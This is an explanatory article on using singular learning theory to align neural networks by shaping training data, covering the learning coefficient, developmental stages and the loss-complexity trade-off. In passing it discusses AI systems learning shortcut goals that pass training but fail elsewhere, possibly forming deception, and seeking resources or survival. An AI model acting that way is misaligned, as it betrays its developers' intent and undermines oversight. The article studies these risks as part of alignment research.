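# Aligning AI by controlling how training data shapes a network's internal structure

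## What does it mean to align a model through its training data?

AI alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI system tries to do what people want. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs that learn most of their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by engineers. Developers therefore control that behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the examples, running the training and testing the result. Between 2024 and 2026, researchers at Timaeus, an alignment research organisation, and then at its successor, Resolution, tried to make this control more direct using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. They want principled reasons to expect that good behaviour in training and testing will carry over to situations that nobody can easily control.

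The programme starts from the observation that two networks can perform equally well on the training data but compute their answers in different ways, and so behave differently on other inputs. For example, a network can learn to tell well-formed strings of brackets from malformed ones by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets or by checking that the brackets nest. If every malformed string in training has unequal numbers, both rules score perfectly, but they disagree about "))((", which has equal numbers and doesn't nest. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks on such data in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, and some followed each rule.

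Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification when the training data do not single out one solution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, where models with equally strong scores on held-out data (examples set aside for testing) behaved very differently in deployment. More testing on the same kind of held-out data does not help. As *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) points out, the training objective measures error only on examples from the training distribution, which leaves performance elsewhere unconstrained. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives an example in which the training data did not single out the intended goal. An agent was trained on a video game in which it had to collect a coin that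 always sat at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to move right rather than to collect the coin, which became apparent only once the coin was somewhere else.

### Alignment methods as changes to the data

Most current alignment methods change the training examples and let training determine which solution the network learns. In supervised fine-tuning, developers take a network that already predicts text and train it further on a smaller set of good answers. This changes the data distribution, meaning the probabilities with which different examples appear in training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also changes it, though less obviously. People compare the model's answers, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and further training makes high-scoring answers more probable. Constitutional AI replaces much of the human feedback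 with a model's judgements based on a list of written principles. Direct preference optimisation trains directly on the comparisons, without a reward model.

Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, describe all of these as ways of modifying the effective data distribution. Each changes what training encourages on which inputs, and none edits the network's algorithm directly. In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it produces itself, so the distribution shifts as the model changes. The paper lists this as an unsolved difficulty for its own approach. A theory that treats the data as fixed fits fine-tuning well but fits long reinforcement-learning runs much less well.

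These methods are surprisingly good at turning text predictors into assistants. But researchers have found that safety fine-tuning is easy to undo, and Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer from this that it makes shallow changes to the network. Their diagnosis is that developers act on the data distribution but care about generalisation, meaning what the model does on inputs unlike those it trained on. The data distribution shapes the loss landscape, the landscape guides training, training builds the internal structure (the algorithms and representations the network uses to compute its outputs), and that structure determines how the model generalises.

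The middle of this chain comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They proposed a correspondence between four kinds of structure, which later work calls the "S4 correspondence":

- structure in the data, such as repeated phrases or matching brackets;
- structure in the geometry of the loss;
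- structure in the learning process, such as the stages through which a network passes;
- structure in the computation, such as the parts of the network that handle a particular pattern.

Aligning a model through its data requires a chain of causes from the data to the behaviour. A correspondence is a weaker claim, since it requires only that a pattern in the data has a counterpart in the other three. Factors other than data also influence behaviour. In the bracket networks, depth, the random starting weights and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) all affected which rule emerged from the same kind of data. Steering a model through its data therefore requires holding these factors fixed or knowing what they do.

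### Loss, posterior and singular models

The weights of a network are its adjustable numbers, up to trillions of them. The loss measures how badly a given setting of the weights does on the data. For a language model it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word or word fragment that actually came next, averaged over the text. If each setting of the weights is a point on a map and the loss is the height of the ground there, the result is the loss landscape, and the ground around a low point is a basin. Gradient descent walks downhill in small steps:

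w ← w − η∇L(w)

where w stands for the weights, L for the loss, ∇L for its slope and η for the size of the step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual form, estimates the slope from a small batch of examples at each step, so the path is noisy.

SGD finishes at one point. Singular learning theory (SLT), which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed over more than two decades, mostly concerns a probability distribution over all the points. It starts with a prior, φ(w), which expresses how plausible each setting of the weights is before any data arrive. After n examples, Bayes's rule reweights the prior according to how well each setting predicted them. The result is the posterior:

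p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) · exp(−n Lₙ(w))

Here Lₙ is the average loss on the n examples. Because n multiplies the loss inside the exponential, the posterior concentrates on weights with low loss as n grows. The local posterior is the same distribution restricted to the neighbourhood of one trained set of weights.

It remains open whether SGD ends up where the posterior is concentrated. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) cites some theoretical and empirical support but calls the link a hypothesis. Levine treats it as a central open question, but notes that others have derived SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. A full account of training would also need to cover time. *An Eyring-Kramers Formula for Singular Wells* (2026) distinguishes the share of probability that a basin holds in the long run from the time that noisy training takes to leave it, and both matter to such an account.

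Singular learning theory is named for models that break either of two assumptions in classical statistics. The first is that any two different parameter settings give different predictions. The second is that the predictions respond to every infinitesimal change in the parameters (formally, that the Fisher information matrix, which measures this response, is positive definite). A model that meets both conditions is called regular, and one that breaks either is called singular. Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus, summarized the two conditions on the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024) by saying that changing the parameter changes the model.

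The classical formulas assume that the loss curves upwards in every direction around the best solution, but neural networks routinely break this assumption. Gietelink Oldenziel's lecture slides use the example of a network with two weights, a and b, whose output for an input x is a·tanh(bx). If either weight is zero, the output is zero whatever the other weight is. The function that always returns zero therefore corresponds to two whole lines of weights, which cross at the origin, and moving along either line leaves the loss unchanged. Larger networks have many more ways to change the weights without changing the output. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) lists symmetries, redundant parameters and scaling invariances as sources.

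### The local learning coefficient

SLT replaces the bowl with a measurement of volume. Take a trained set of weights w* at the bottom of a basin, choose a small tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks, so does the volume. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapting a theorem of Watanabe's, define the local learning coefficient (LLC), λ, as the exponent in the law

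V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

with c a constant. (In some cases a power of log(1/ε) multiplies the right-hand side.)

Two losses with one weight each show how this works. The loss w² stays within ε when w is between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. The loss w⁴ stays within ε when w is between −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), an interval of length 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4.

| Tolerance ε | Length of the low-loss interval, loss w² | Length of the low-loss interval, loss w⁴ |
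|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.63 |
| 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 0.000001 | 0.002 | 0.063 |

Each time the tolerance becomes a hundred times stricter, the first interval shrinks tenfold, while the second shrinks only about threefold because the w⁴ basin is flatter at the bottom.

In a regular model with d weights, the LLC is always d/2. If some weights are free, it is half the number of directions in which the loss changes. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023) gives an example in which moving from one solution to another constrains three more parameters and raises the LLC from 7 to 8.5. But counting directions does not always work. The tutorial *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* considers a loss with no curvature at its minimum, where the count gives an effective dimension of zero even though the loss varies.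 Counting also fails for the two-weight network above. If the correct output is always zero, its loss near the origin is proportional to a²b². Levine calculates that the low-loss area for a²b² shrinks like ε^(1/2) times a logarithm, so the LLC is 1/2, compared with 1 for a regular model with two weights.

A flatter basin counts as a simpler solution because it takes less information to specify. Reaching a given loss in a sharp basin requires specifying the weights to many digits, while rough values are enough in a flat one. Lau and colleagues quantify this with the LLC, which is approximately the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. This is half a bit for a loss of w² and a quarter of a bit for w⁴. Simplicity in this sense is not the same as network size, since two solutions for the same billion-weight network can have very different LLCs.

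A basin's flatness affects the posterior. With n examples, the posterior concentrates on parameters whose loss is within roughly 1/n of the minimum, so the weight of a basin shrinks roughly like n^(−λ). If the w² and w⁴ basins had equal minimum loss, the odds in favour of the flatter one would grow like n^(1/4), apart from constants. They would be about ten to one after 10,000 examples and thirty to one after a million. Watanabe's expansion of the free energy, the negative logarithm of a basin's unnormalised weight, gives the exact statement.

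The LLC does not measure curvature, so "flat" can mislead here. A loss of 100w² rises much more steeply than w², yet both have an LLC of 1/2, and the difference in steepness affects only the constant c. Ignoring steepness makes sense because rescaling the weights changes the curvature without changing the solution, while Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible change of variables. However, the exponent determines which solution has more low-loss weights only when the tolerance ε is small enough. A very shallow bowl such as w²/10,000 has more low-loss weights than w⁴ until ε falls below about 0.00000001. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) therefore estimates the volumes themselves to compare networks from unrelated parts of the landscape.

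Nobody can calculate the local learning coefficient (LLC) of a large network by hand, so researchers estimate it. They sample weights around the trained ones with a noisy form of gradient descent (stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, SGLD) and record how far the loss rises on average. Lau and colleagues did this for ResNet18, an image classifier. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum were each associated with a lower LLC and better accuracy on test images, even though most of the runs reached almost zero training loss. The estimate therefore reflects differences that the training loss doesn't, but the test images came from the same source as the training images.

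Wang and colleagues found evidence that a low LLC also means a simple algorithm. They estimated a separate LLC for each attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the text) in a two-layer language model. In the second layer, heads with low LLCs tended to follow short rules, such as continuing a phrase that had appeared before. Heads with high LLCs had memorised a larger number of common word sequences. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of their estimates more than the exact values, and the model was tiny.

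The simpler solution may still not be the intended one. Levine notes that the theory does not rule out a shortcut that imitates the intended behaviour on the training distribution but fails beyond it. Which rule is simpler can also depend on the network. Li and colleagues found that weight decay pushed two-layer networks towards checking the nesting of brackets, and one- and three-layer networks towards counting them.

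The LLC of a regular model is d/2 whatever the data, but the LLC of a singular model, such as a neural network, depends on the data. The loss is an average over the examples, so changing the data distribution changes the loss landscape and, as Wang and Murfet stress, the LLC of each solution. In principle, a developer could therefore make an unwanted solution more complex relative to the wanted one using only examples on which both give the same, correct answer.

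## How did a programme for observing training become one for steering it?

The programme began with a summit on SLT and alignment in June 2023. *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* (Lin, 2023) announced a week of tutorials on the mathematics, followed by a week of research talks. Shortly afterwards, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel et al., 2023) set out a research agenda. At the time, most researchers studying the inside of neural networks worked on mechanistic interpretability, which analyses a trained network to find its algorithms. Developmental interpretability would instead study how those algorithms form during training, much as a developmental biologist learns about an animal by following the embryo.

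The agenda relied on phase transitions, which are abrupt switches from one kind of solution to another. In SLT, the posterior can jump between very different regions of weight space as data accumulate. Researchers had also seen networks acquire abilities suddenly during training, and Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of these events were phase transitions in the SLT sense. They admitted that the link was unclear, because a training run resembles a single particle more than a whole distribution, and physicists don't speak of phase transitions in a single particle. They still expected a link because the loss landscape shapes both the path of training and the posterior.

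They hoped to detect when a network's structure changed and which weights had changed. Safety testers would then know when and where to look for signs of deception, for example. In the best case, developers could prevent misaligned values or dangerous capabilities from forming, or abort the training run. Control over training was therefore part of the plan from the start, but the agenda contained no method for choosing data to produce a desired structure. It included the question of which "susceptibilities" to measure, but only for detecting transitions.

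John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, commented on *Towards Developmental Interpretability* that its case for studying transitions was too modest. Between transitions a network changes slowly, so an observer can extrapolate and has time to react. Extrapolation fails at a transition, which makes transitions the most important events to detect. The agenda also listed four ways in which it could fail:

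- Transitions might be too infrequent, with most important structure forming gradually.
- They might be too frequent to sort through.
- Each might be too large, involving most of the network at once.
- The structures they produce might be too isolated to add up to an understanding of the whole network.

### What Timaeus found in 2024

The founders of Timaeus announced it on 22 October 2023, with Hoogland as executive director. It began with four people and about $145,000. In a progress report in February 2024, Timaeus named two main uncertainties. One was whether SLT was useful for deep learning, since nobody knew if its central quantities could be estimated in large networks or if its predictions held for realistic ones. The other was how often structure forms in phase transitions, and whether researchers could detect those transitions.

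Timaeus reported accurate LLC estimates for deep linear networks of up to 100 million weights. Because these networks only multiply and add, mathematicians can calculate the true LLC and check the estimates against it. This is a good test of the estimator, but it is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate for language models, where nobody knows the true value.

The main evidence on how structure forms came from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained two small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. One had about three million weights and learned to predict text. They estimated its LLC repeatedly during training and drew a boundary wherever the LLC briefly stopped rising or falling, which gave five stages. They then looked for changes in the network that coincided with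 each one.

| Training steps | What the language model acquired |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which word fragment tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three or four fragments, and use of position in the text |
| 6,500–8,500 | Attention heads that look back at the previous fragment |
| 8,500–17,000 | Attention heads that continue a repeated phrase |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

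The heads that formed in the third and fourth stages work together as an "induction circuit". If "Prior Art" has appeared in a document and "Prior" appears again, the circuit raises the probability of "Art". Researchers at Anthropic had already found this circuit in similar networks, and Hoogland and colleagues used the same design to compare results. They showed that the LLC marked the period when the circuit formed, even though calculating it required no information about the circuit.

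The second transformer, with about 50,000 weights, had to infer a linear rule from example inputs and outputs and apply it to a new input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best guess without them. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000 it learned to use the examples. Over the next two stages, up to step 320,000, it kept improving on typical sequences but generalised worse to sequences with unusually large inputs, which is the kind of change that matters for alignment. The estimated LLC fell sharply over the same two stages. Many weights in the network's final layers went to zero, which may explain part of the fall.

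The matches are weaker evidence than advance predictions would have been, because the researchers searched for changes after drawing the stage boundaries. They found no significant changes in the last stage of either network. In the language model, the heads that would form the induction circuit began to work together during the second stage, before the circuit had any measurable effect on the output. The LLC also fell during the third stage, whereas in the standard SLT account a transition trades higher complexity for lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues call a full explanation of such falls an open problem, and they leave the question of whether changes in the geometry cause changes in structure to future work.

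Timaeus nevertheless became much more confident that enough of the important structure forms in discrete stages for the approach to work. In the 2023 agenda, Hoogland and colleagues had only a working hypothesis that enough of a network forms in phase transitions, and they did not believe that everything does. Timaeus also began to write about "developmental stages" instead of phase transitions, because some of the changes took thousands of training steps, too long to call sudden. The new term fits the evidence better, but adopting it meant giving up part of the original argument, since Wentworth's case for watching transitions depended on their being too fast to extrapolate.

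### From whole networks to the effect of data

An LLC for the whole network shows that something has changed but not where. Later in 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each attention head, which helped to locate the changes. The heads' LLC curves were similar early in training and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, and the groups matched the jobs that the researchers had identified by other means.

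Wang and colleagues also estimated the LLC of each head on computer code from GitHub instead of the mixed text used in training, without changing the trained network. As they predicted, the values were higher for the heads that continue repeated phrases, because code repeats variable names and syntax, and lower for heads that had memorised sequences rare in code.

The measurement also distinguished two heads that had looked alike. Both continued repeated phrases, and their LLCs on the training text were almost identical, but one had a much higher LLC on code. Wang and colleagues then disabled each head in turn and looked at which predictions suffered most. Without the higher-scoring head, these tended to be predictions involving punctuation and syntax, which independently confirmed the specialisation suggested by the LLC.

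This experiment was a step towards steering because it treated the data as a variable, but it compared only two fixed datasets and did not change how the network was trained. To choose training data, a developer needs to know how the network would respond to a small change in the mixture. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, April 2025) introduced susceptibilities to measure that response. For a part of the network such as an attention head, the paper describes the susceptibility as a kind of rate of change of the LLC. It presented susceptibilities as a tool for interpretability, and its experiments used them to find structure in a trained model rather than to alter one.

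### Reading and writing

By then the researchers had made steering an explicit goal. In their February 2025 position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues paired interpretability, or "learning to read", with patterning, or "learning to write". Patterning would be a science of which patterns developers put into the training data and how these affect the model. The researchers wanted to move gradually from indirect to direct programming of a model's behaviour.

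The same month, Timaeus described its approach to alignment as controlling the data distribution over the course of training. It had grown to eight people, had about $2.5 million for the year, and had applied its estimation methods to models with billions of weights. It treated writing as a longer-term aim, two or more years away, with better data selection for RLHF as an example. Its nearer-term work included two projects with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI. One was on whether SLT could distinguish a model that had memorised the answers to a test from one that had learned to solve the problems. The other was on how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily someone could steal them.

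Hoogland (2025) argued for the new goal that July in *SLT for AI Safety*. He argued that developers use almost the same methods to make models safer as to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the training data they choose. Alignment is therefore "data engineering", and its central question is which data to use. If researchers could even partly work backwards from learned algorithms to the data that produces them, they could turn a requirement on the algorithm into a change to the data. Hoogland added that success would not guarantee safety on its own and would shift more of the risk burden to other areas of safety research. That September, in a talk titled *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, he again presented interpretability and alignment as two applications of one theory.

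The first experiments came sooner than the two-year horizon suggested. In January 2026, Wang and Murfet inverted measured susceptibilities to choose training data for small networks. They used that data to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit, which researchers had only observed in the 2024 work.

Once the goal was to steer training, researchers had to show that a chosen change in the data would produce a predictable change in the network's structure. Detecting a stage had only required the LLC to change when the structure did. The causal claim is harder to establish, but researchers can test it directly by retraining the network on the altered data.

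Steering also depends less on phase transitions, because researchers can measure how a trained network responds to data whether its structure formed suddenly or gradually. Two of the original worries, that transitions might be too rare or too common, therefore matter less. Timaeus noted in 2025 that SLT can be used for interpretability without studying development. In a later review of *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy considered the agenda among the most interesting in the field but doubted that phase transitions should be at its centre. Kosoy thought that if SLT could explain generalisation, that would be important enough without them.

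### The merger into Resolution

In June 2026, Timaeus and researchers from AISI's alignment team formed a nonprofit called Sequent, which Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced on 10 June in *Sequent*. *Import AI 461*, an AI research newsletter (Clark, 2026), described it as an attempt to create alignment techniques that give higher confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Two weeks after the launch, the founders renamed it Resolution because a former colleague had started a company called Sequent about a month before them (Irving, *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*).

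Geoffrey Irving had been chief scientist at AISI and had earlier helped develop RLHF at OpenAI and DeepMind. Murfet had given up a tenured post in mathematics to direct research at Timaeus. Their organisation plans to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and to automate much of its research.

Resolution uses "higher confidence" to mean having reasons to expect a good outcome before anyone trains a superintelligent system. It considers the empirical work at AI companies unlikely to provide such reasons, because those methods give little insight into when they will fail. Instead, it is looking for a better scientific understanding of deep learning, to which SLT is meant to contribute, and for mathematical guarantees that a training procedure becomes acceptably safe given enough time and data. Resolution does not expect to prove these guarantees for neural networks themselves, so it aims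 to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as possible.

SLT thus became one part of a portfolio, and Resolution states that every part could fail. Resolution's founders expect SLT to show when and how to influence a model, but not how the model should behave. For that they look to other work, particularly scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. One such method is debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Learning theory would help determine whether real training can reach the safe outcomes that such methods achieve in theory.

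Resolution later announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Of this, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the research needs. The money is for researchers, automated reasoning and small or medium-sized experiments, with no large training runs. It covers the whole portfolio, so it can't be compared directly with the $2.5 million that Timaeus had in 2025.

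### How this differs from agent foundations

Earlier theoretical work on alignment included agent foundations, a field that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did much to establish in the 2010s. Researchers in this field start with an ideal agent that has a goal and reasons well. They ask how such an agent should choose when others can predict its choices, how it should reason about mathematical statements it hasn't yet proved, and whether it would let people correct it or switch it off. They want answers that hold however the agent was built. Researchers in the SLT programme instead start with a network and its training data, and ask what training will produce, without assuming that the result has a goal.

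The difference is clearest in how each treats instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources or their own survival. Agent foundations derives this idea by reasoning about what helps an agent reach almost any goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues accept that argument but also treat instrumental convergence as an empirical hypothesis about data. They suggest that the usefulness of such behaviour may be a pattern that large networks repeatedly discover and that training reinforces. If so, a network could learn the behaviour from its data, and researchers could look for the pattern in the data and for the structure it leaves in the network.

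Each approach leaves out something that the other studies. A theorem about ideal agents doesn't show that gradient descent produces anything like such an agent. A theory of learning can in principle describe whatever gradient descent produces, but it needs a separate account of which structures count as goals. In early 2024, Timaeus hoped to supply part of that account itself by studying the kinds of program that training favours, and expected this to improve the theory of goal-directedness and power-seeking.

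Researchers in the two fields also work together. In AXRP's *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory* (2024), Hoogland described a conference called ILIAD that brought together SLT, agent foundations and other theoretical approaches to safety. Resolution lists agent foundations among the areas it wants to draw on, and expects some of its ideas can be applied to existing language models.

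## Why might training find the wrong solution when the data are right?

In the coin game, the training data did not distinguish the intended solution from a different one. SLT suggests that alignment can also fail when the intended solution has the lowest loss, because a limited amount of training can favour a simpler solution that is slightly less accurate.

### The trade-off between loss and complexity

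The argument uses Watanabe's formula for the free energy, F, the negative logarithm of a basin's unnormalised weight in the posterior. A lower free energy therefore means a higher posterior probability. Wang and Murfet give the expansion as

F ≈ n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n − (m − 1)·log log n

Here λ is the LLC and the logarithms are natural. The multiplicity m is a whole number that sets the power of the logarithm in the volume law. The remaining error stays bounded as n grows.

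The first two terms follow roughly from the volume law, under which a basin's weight shrinks like n^(−λ). The loss at the bottom of the basin multiplies that weight by exp(−nLₙ(w*)), and the negative logarithm of the product is n·Lₙ(w*) + λ·log n.

Now compare a simple solution u with a complex solution v. Subtracting one free energy from the other, and ignoring the smaller terms, gives the log-odds in favour of u:

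log [p(u)/p(v)] ≈ n·(L(v) − L(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u))·log n

If the two losses are equal, the first term vanishes and the simpler solution wins by a margin that grows with n. If the simpler solution has the higher loss, the first term counts against it in proportion to n, while its advantage in complexity grows only like log n, so it can win when n is small but must lose once n is large enough. Watanabe calls this kind of selection among solutions within one network internal model selection.

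Suppose the simpler solution has an LLC lower by 5 and a loss higher by 0.001. The odds are even when n/ln n = 5/0.001 = 5,000, or near n = 54,500.

| Examples | Cost of the higher loss | Advantage of the lower LLC | Log-odds for the simpler solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 34.5 | 33.5 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 46.1 | 36.1 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 54.1 | 4.1 |
| 54,500 | 54.5 | 54.5 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 60 | 55.0 | −5.0 |
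| 100,000 | 100 | 57.6 | −42.4 |

The change is abrupt, a phase transition in the SLT sense. At 50,000 examples the odds are about 60 to 1 in favor of the simpler solution, and at 60,000 they are about 150 to 1 against it.

A loss gap of 0.001 could arise if the simpler solution had one extra unit of loss on one example in a thousand. If such examples were twice as common and the LLCs stayed the same, the switch would come at about 25,000 examples. The calculation leaves out the multiplicity and the constants, including the effect of the prior. A difference of one in the multiplicity would move the switch by about 5%, but the constants could matter more.

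### A simple misaligned solution

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues apply the formula to alignment by supposing that u is simple but misaligned and v is complex but aligned. They imagine developers who provide a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications, which together single out one way of behaving. That behaviour has the lowest loss, so the posterior concentrates on it given enough data, but with less data it can concentrate on a simplified version of what the developers meant.

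Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues expect such shortcuts to exist because human values involve many contingent rules, edge cases and subtle moral distinctions. A heuristic that complies on most training inputs could need far fewer effective parameters than the full set of rules. According to the formula, the most vulnerable parts of a specification are exceptions that are complex to represent but rarely come up, since learning them raises the LLC while barely lowering the loss. They add that compressing a model to run on a phone or a robot also sacrifices accuracy for simplicity, which could make the problem worse.

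To apply this account of the posterior to real training, they assume that at each step SGD favours what the posterior would favour given some number of examples, and that this number rises during training.

### A network that generalises and then memorises

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) looked for this pattern in a problem like the linear-rule one from the 2024 work on developmental stages. Each training sequence contained 16 pairs of inputs and outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Each input was eight numbers, and its output was a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight multipliers used in a sequence, which they call a task, came from a fixed list. They varied the length of the list from 1 to 32,768 tasks and also trained a network that got a new task for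 every sequence. All the networks had 2.65 million weights, started from the same values, and trained for 150,000 steps.

A network can do well here by memorising the list of tasks and working out which one best fits the pairs it has seen, or by using ridge regression, a standard statistical method that fits any linear rule without the list. Memorising gives a lower training loss for every finite list, but its advantage shrinks as the list gets longer. Ridge regression does better on tasks that aren't on the list.

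Networks trained on very few tasks memorised them from the start. With 16 to 128 tasks, the networks' loss on new tasks first fell towards that of ridge regression, then rose as they memorised the training tasks. The loss began to rise at about step 2,600 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128. Networks trained on 362 tasks or more approached ridge regression and stayed close to it.

The trade-off explains the detour only if memorising is the more complex solution for lists of intermediate length. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimated the LLC of the fully trained networks. The LLC of the memorising networks rose with the number of tasks and overtook that of ridge regression around the list length at which the detour began. For shorter lists, memorising was both simpler and more accurate, so the formula gives no reason to expect a detour.

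The match is good but incomplete, and the explanation came after other researchers had reported the detour. The LLC of the memorising networks stopped rising once there were more than 32 tasks. This surprised Carroll and colleagues and may mean that these networks only approximated the ideal memorising strategy. The formula also implies that networks should always stop using ridge regression eventually, but those trained on long lists of tasks never did. Carroll and colleagues suggest three possible reasons but don't choose between them: limited capacity, too little training, and a real difference between SGD and Bayesian inference.

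Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, found the same shift from generalising to memorising in three settings, including linear regression. They modelled training as a Bayesian learner that moves probability between the two strategies according to their loss and complexity. With three fitted parameters, the model predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly throughout training, including under conditions not used to fit it. The model doesn't use the networks' weights, so its measure of complexity isn't the LLC. The result therefore supports a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not SLT's version of it specifically.

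### Does gradient descent behave like Bayesian inference?

The older case for treating SGD as Bayesian is based on its noise. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) showed that SGD would sample from a posterior if its noise had the right strength and were the same everywhere and in every direction. Real SGD noise doesn't meet this condition, so experiments are needed to find out how closely SGD matches posterior sampling in practice.

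Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, trained between 10,000 and a million networks for each comparison, stopping each one once it classified every training example correctly. They counted how often the networks arrived at each labelling of a test set, and estimated how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same labelling. The two sets of probabilities correlated strongly, even though the second set ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. Batch size and the choice of optimiser had only second-order effects.

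Wang and Murfet cite this evidence for the link between SGD and the posterior, but it has an important gap for alignment. Mingard and colleagues treated two networks as the same function if they agreed on the test set, so the experiment can't show which of two solutions SGD favours if both agree on ordinary test examples but differ elsewhere. Mingard and colleagues also estimated the Bayesian probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

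Later researchers sampled random weights directly. In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024), Peleg and Hein drew weights at random until the network fitted a small training set of at most 32 examples. Networks trained with SGD generalised better than these random ones, so SGD had a bias of its own. Yang and colleagues reached roughly the opposite conclusion with larger training sets.

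Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, examined the range in between. They used a method from statistical physics to estimate how many settings of the weights achieve each combination of training and test accuracy. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the advantage of gradient-based training over random sampling generally shrank. This suggests that the Bayesian account becomes more accurate with more data. However, the networks had at most about 152,000 weights, each restricted to +1 or −1, and equal accuracy doesn't show that two methods find the same solutions.

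Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, studied gradient descent with equal random noise in every direction, in the limit of small learning rates. For example, the loss x⁴y² is zero along two crossing lines, with an LLC of 1/2 along y = 0 and 1/4 along x = 0. A point that starts on y = 0 wanders until it reaches the line x = 0, then stays on that line. Larsson's mathematical analysis suggests that, in general, training drifts towards solutions with a lower LLC, and that the pull becomes extremely strong close to them.

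Larsson derives a candidate for the limiting motion but doesn't prove that training converges to it. The result also covers only movement between connected solutions with the same loss. It supports the claim that training ends up at the simpler of two equally accurate solutions, but doesn't address the case in which the simpler one is less accurate.

Other work shows that the analogy has limits. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that gradient descent without noise can get stuck in a local minimum, while the posterior cannot. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* warns against equating the number of examples with training time. Carroll and colleagues used every sequence once, so the two grew together. When developers train repeatedly on a fixed dataset, n stays constant, and the formula doesn't predict when the network will move from one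 solution to another. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to reinforcement learning, describes the connection to SGD as conjectural.

### Is SLT the right theory of deep learning?

Joar Skalse, who worked with Mingard, accepts that SGD is close to Bayesian sampling but doubts that SLT explains why neural networks generalise. In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023), he argues that a network's biases depend on its prior and on which function each setting of the weights produces, and that SLT abstracts away from both. SLT does link a low learning coefficient λ to low prediction error (Levine gives the expected Bayesian error as λ/n), but Skalse considers this uninformative unless the problems that are likely under the learner's prior resemble real-world ones.

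Skalse's counterexample is a learner that fits fourth-degree polynomials using 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is the product of five parameters, so those five can vary in many ways without changing it. Skalse argued that this learner would be biased toward a complicated polynomial over a simpler one that fits the data equally well. Murfet replied that the LLC measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct solution within a particular model, which may not match how briefly the function can be described. Murfet wasn't sure which polynomial had the lower LLC, but agreed that such learners could exist.

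Murfet and Skalse ended up agreeing on a good deal. Murfet said SLT comes close to explaining how models with so many parameters can generalise at all, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. Skalse said this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also conceded that some popular accounts had given readers the wrong impression, and saw SLT's value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse called the polynomial example "pathological" and thought a low LLC almost certainly does go with simplicity in neural networks.

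Dmitry Vaintrob makes a different objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. The free energy formula holds as n grows while the network stays fixed, but real networks have so many weights that the necessary n may be too large to reach in practice. One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a network's weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. SLT gives a simple answer if some components of the matrix matter and the rest are exactly zero. In real networks the components range gradually from large to small, and setting the small ones to zero gives the wrong growth rate for the free energy.

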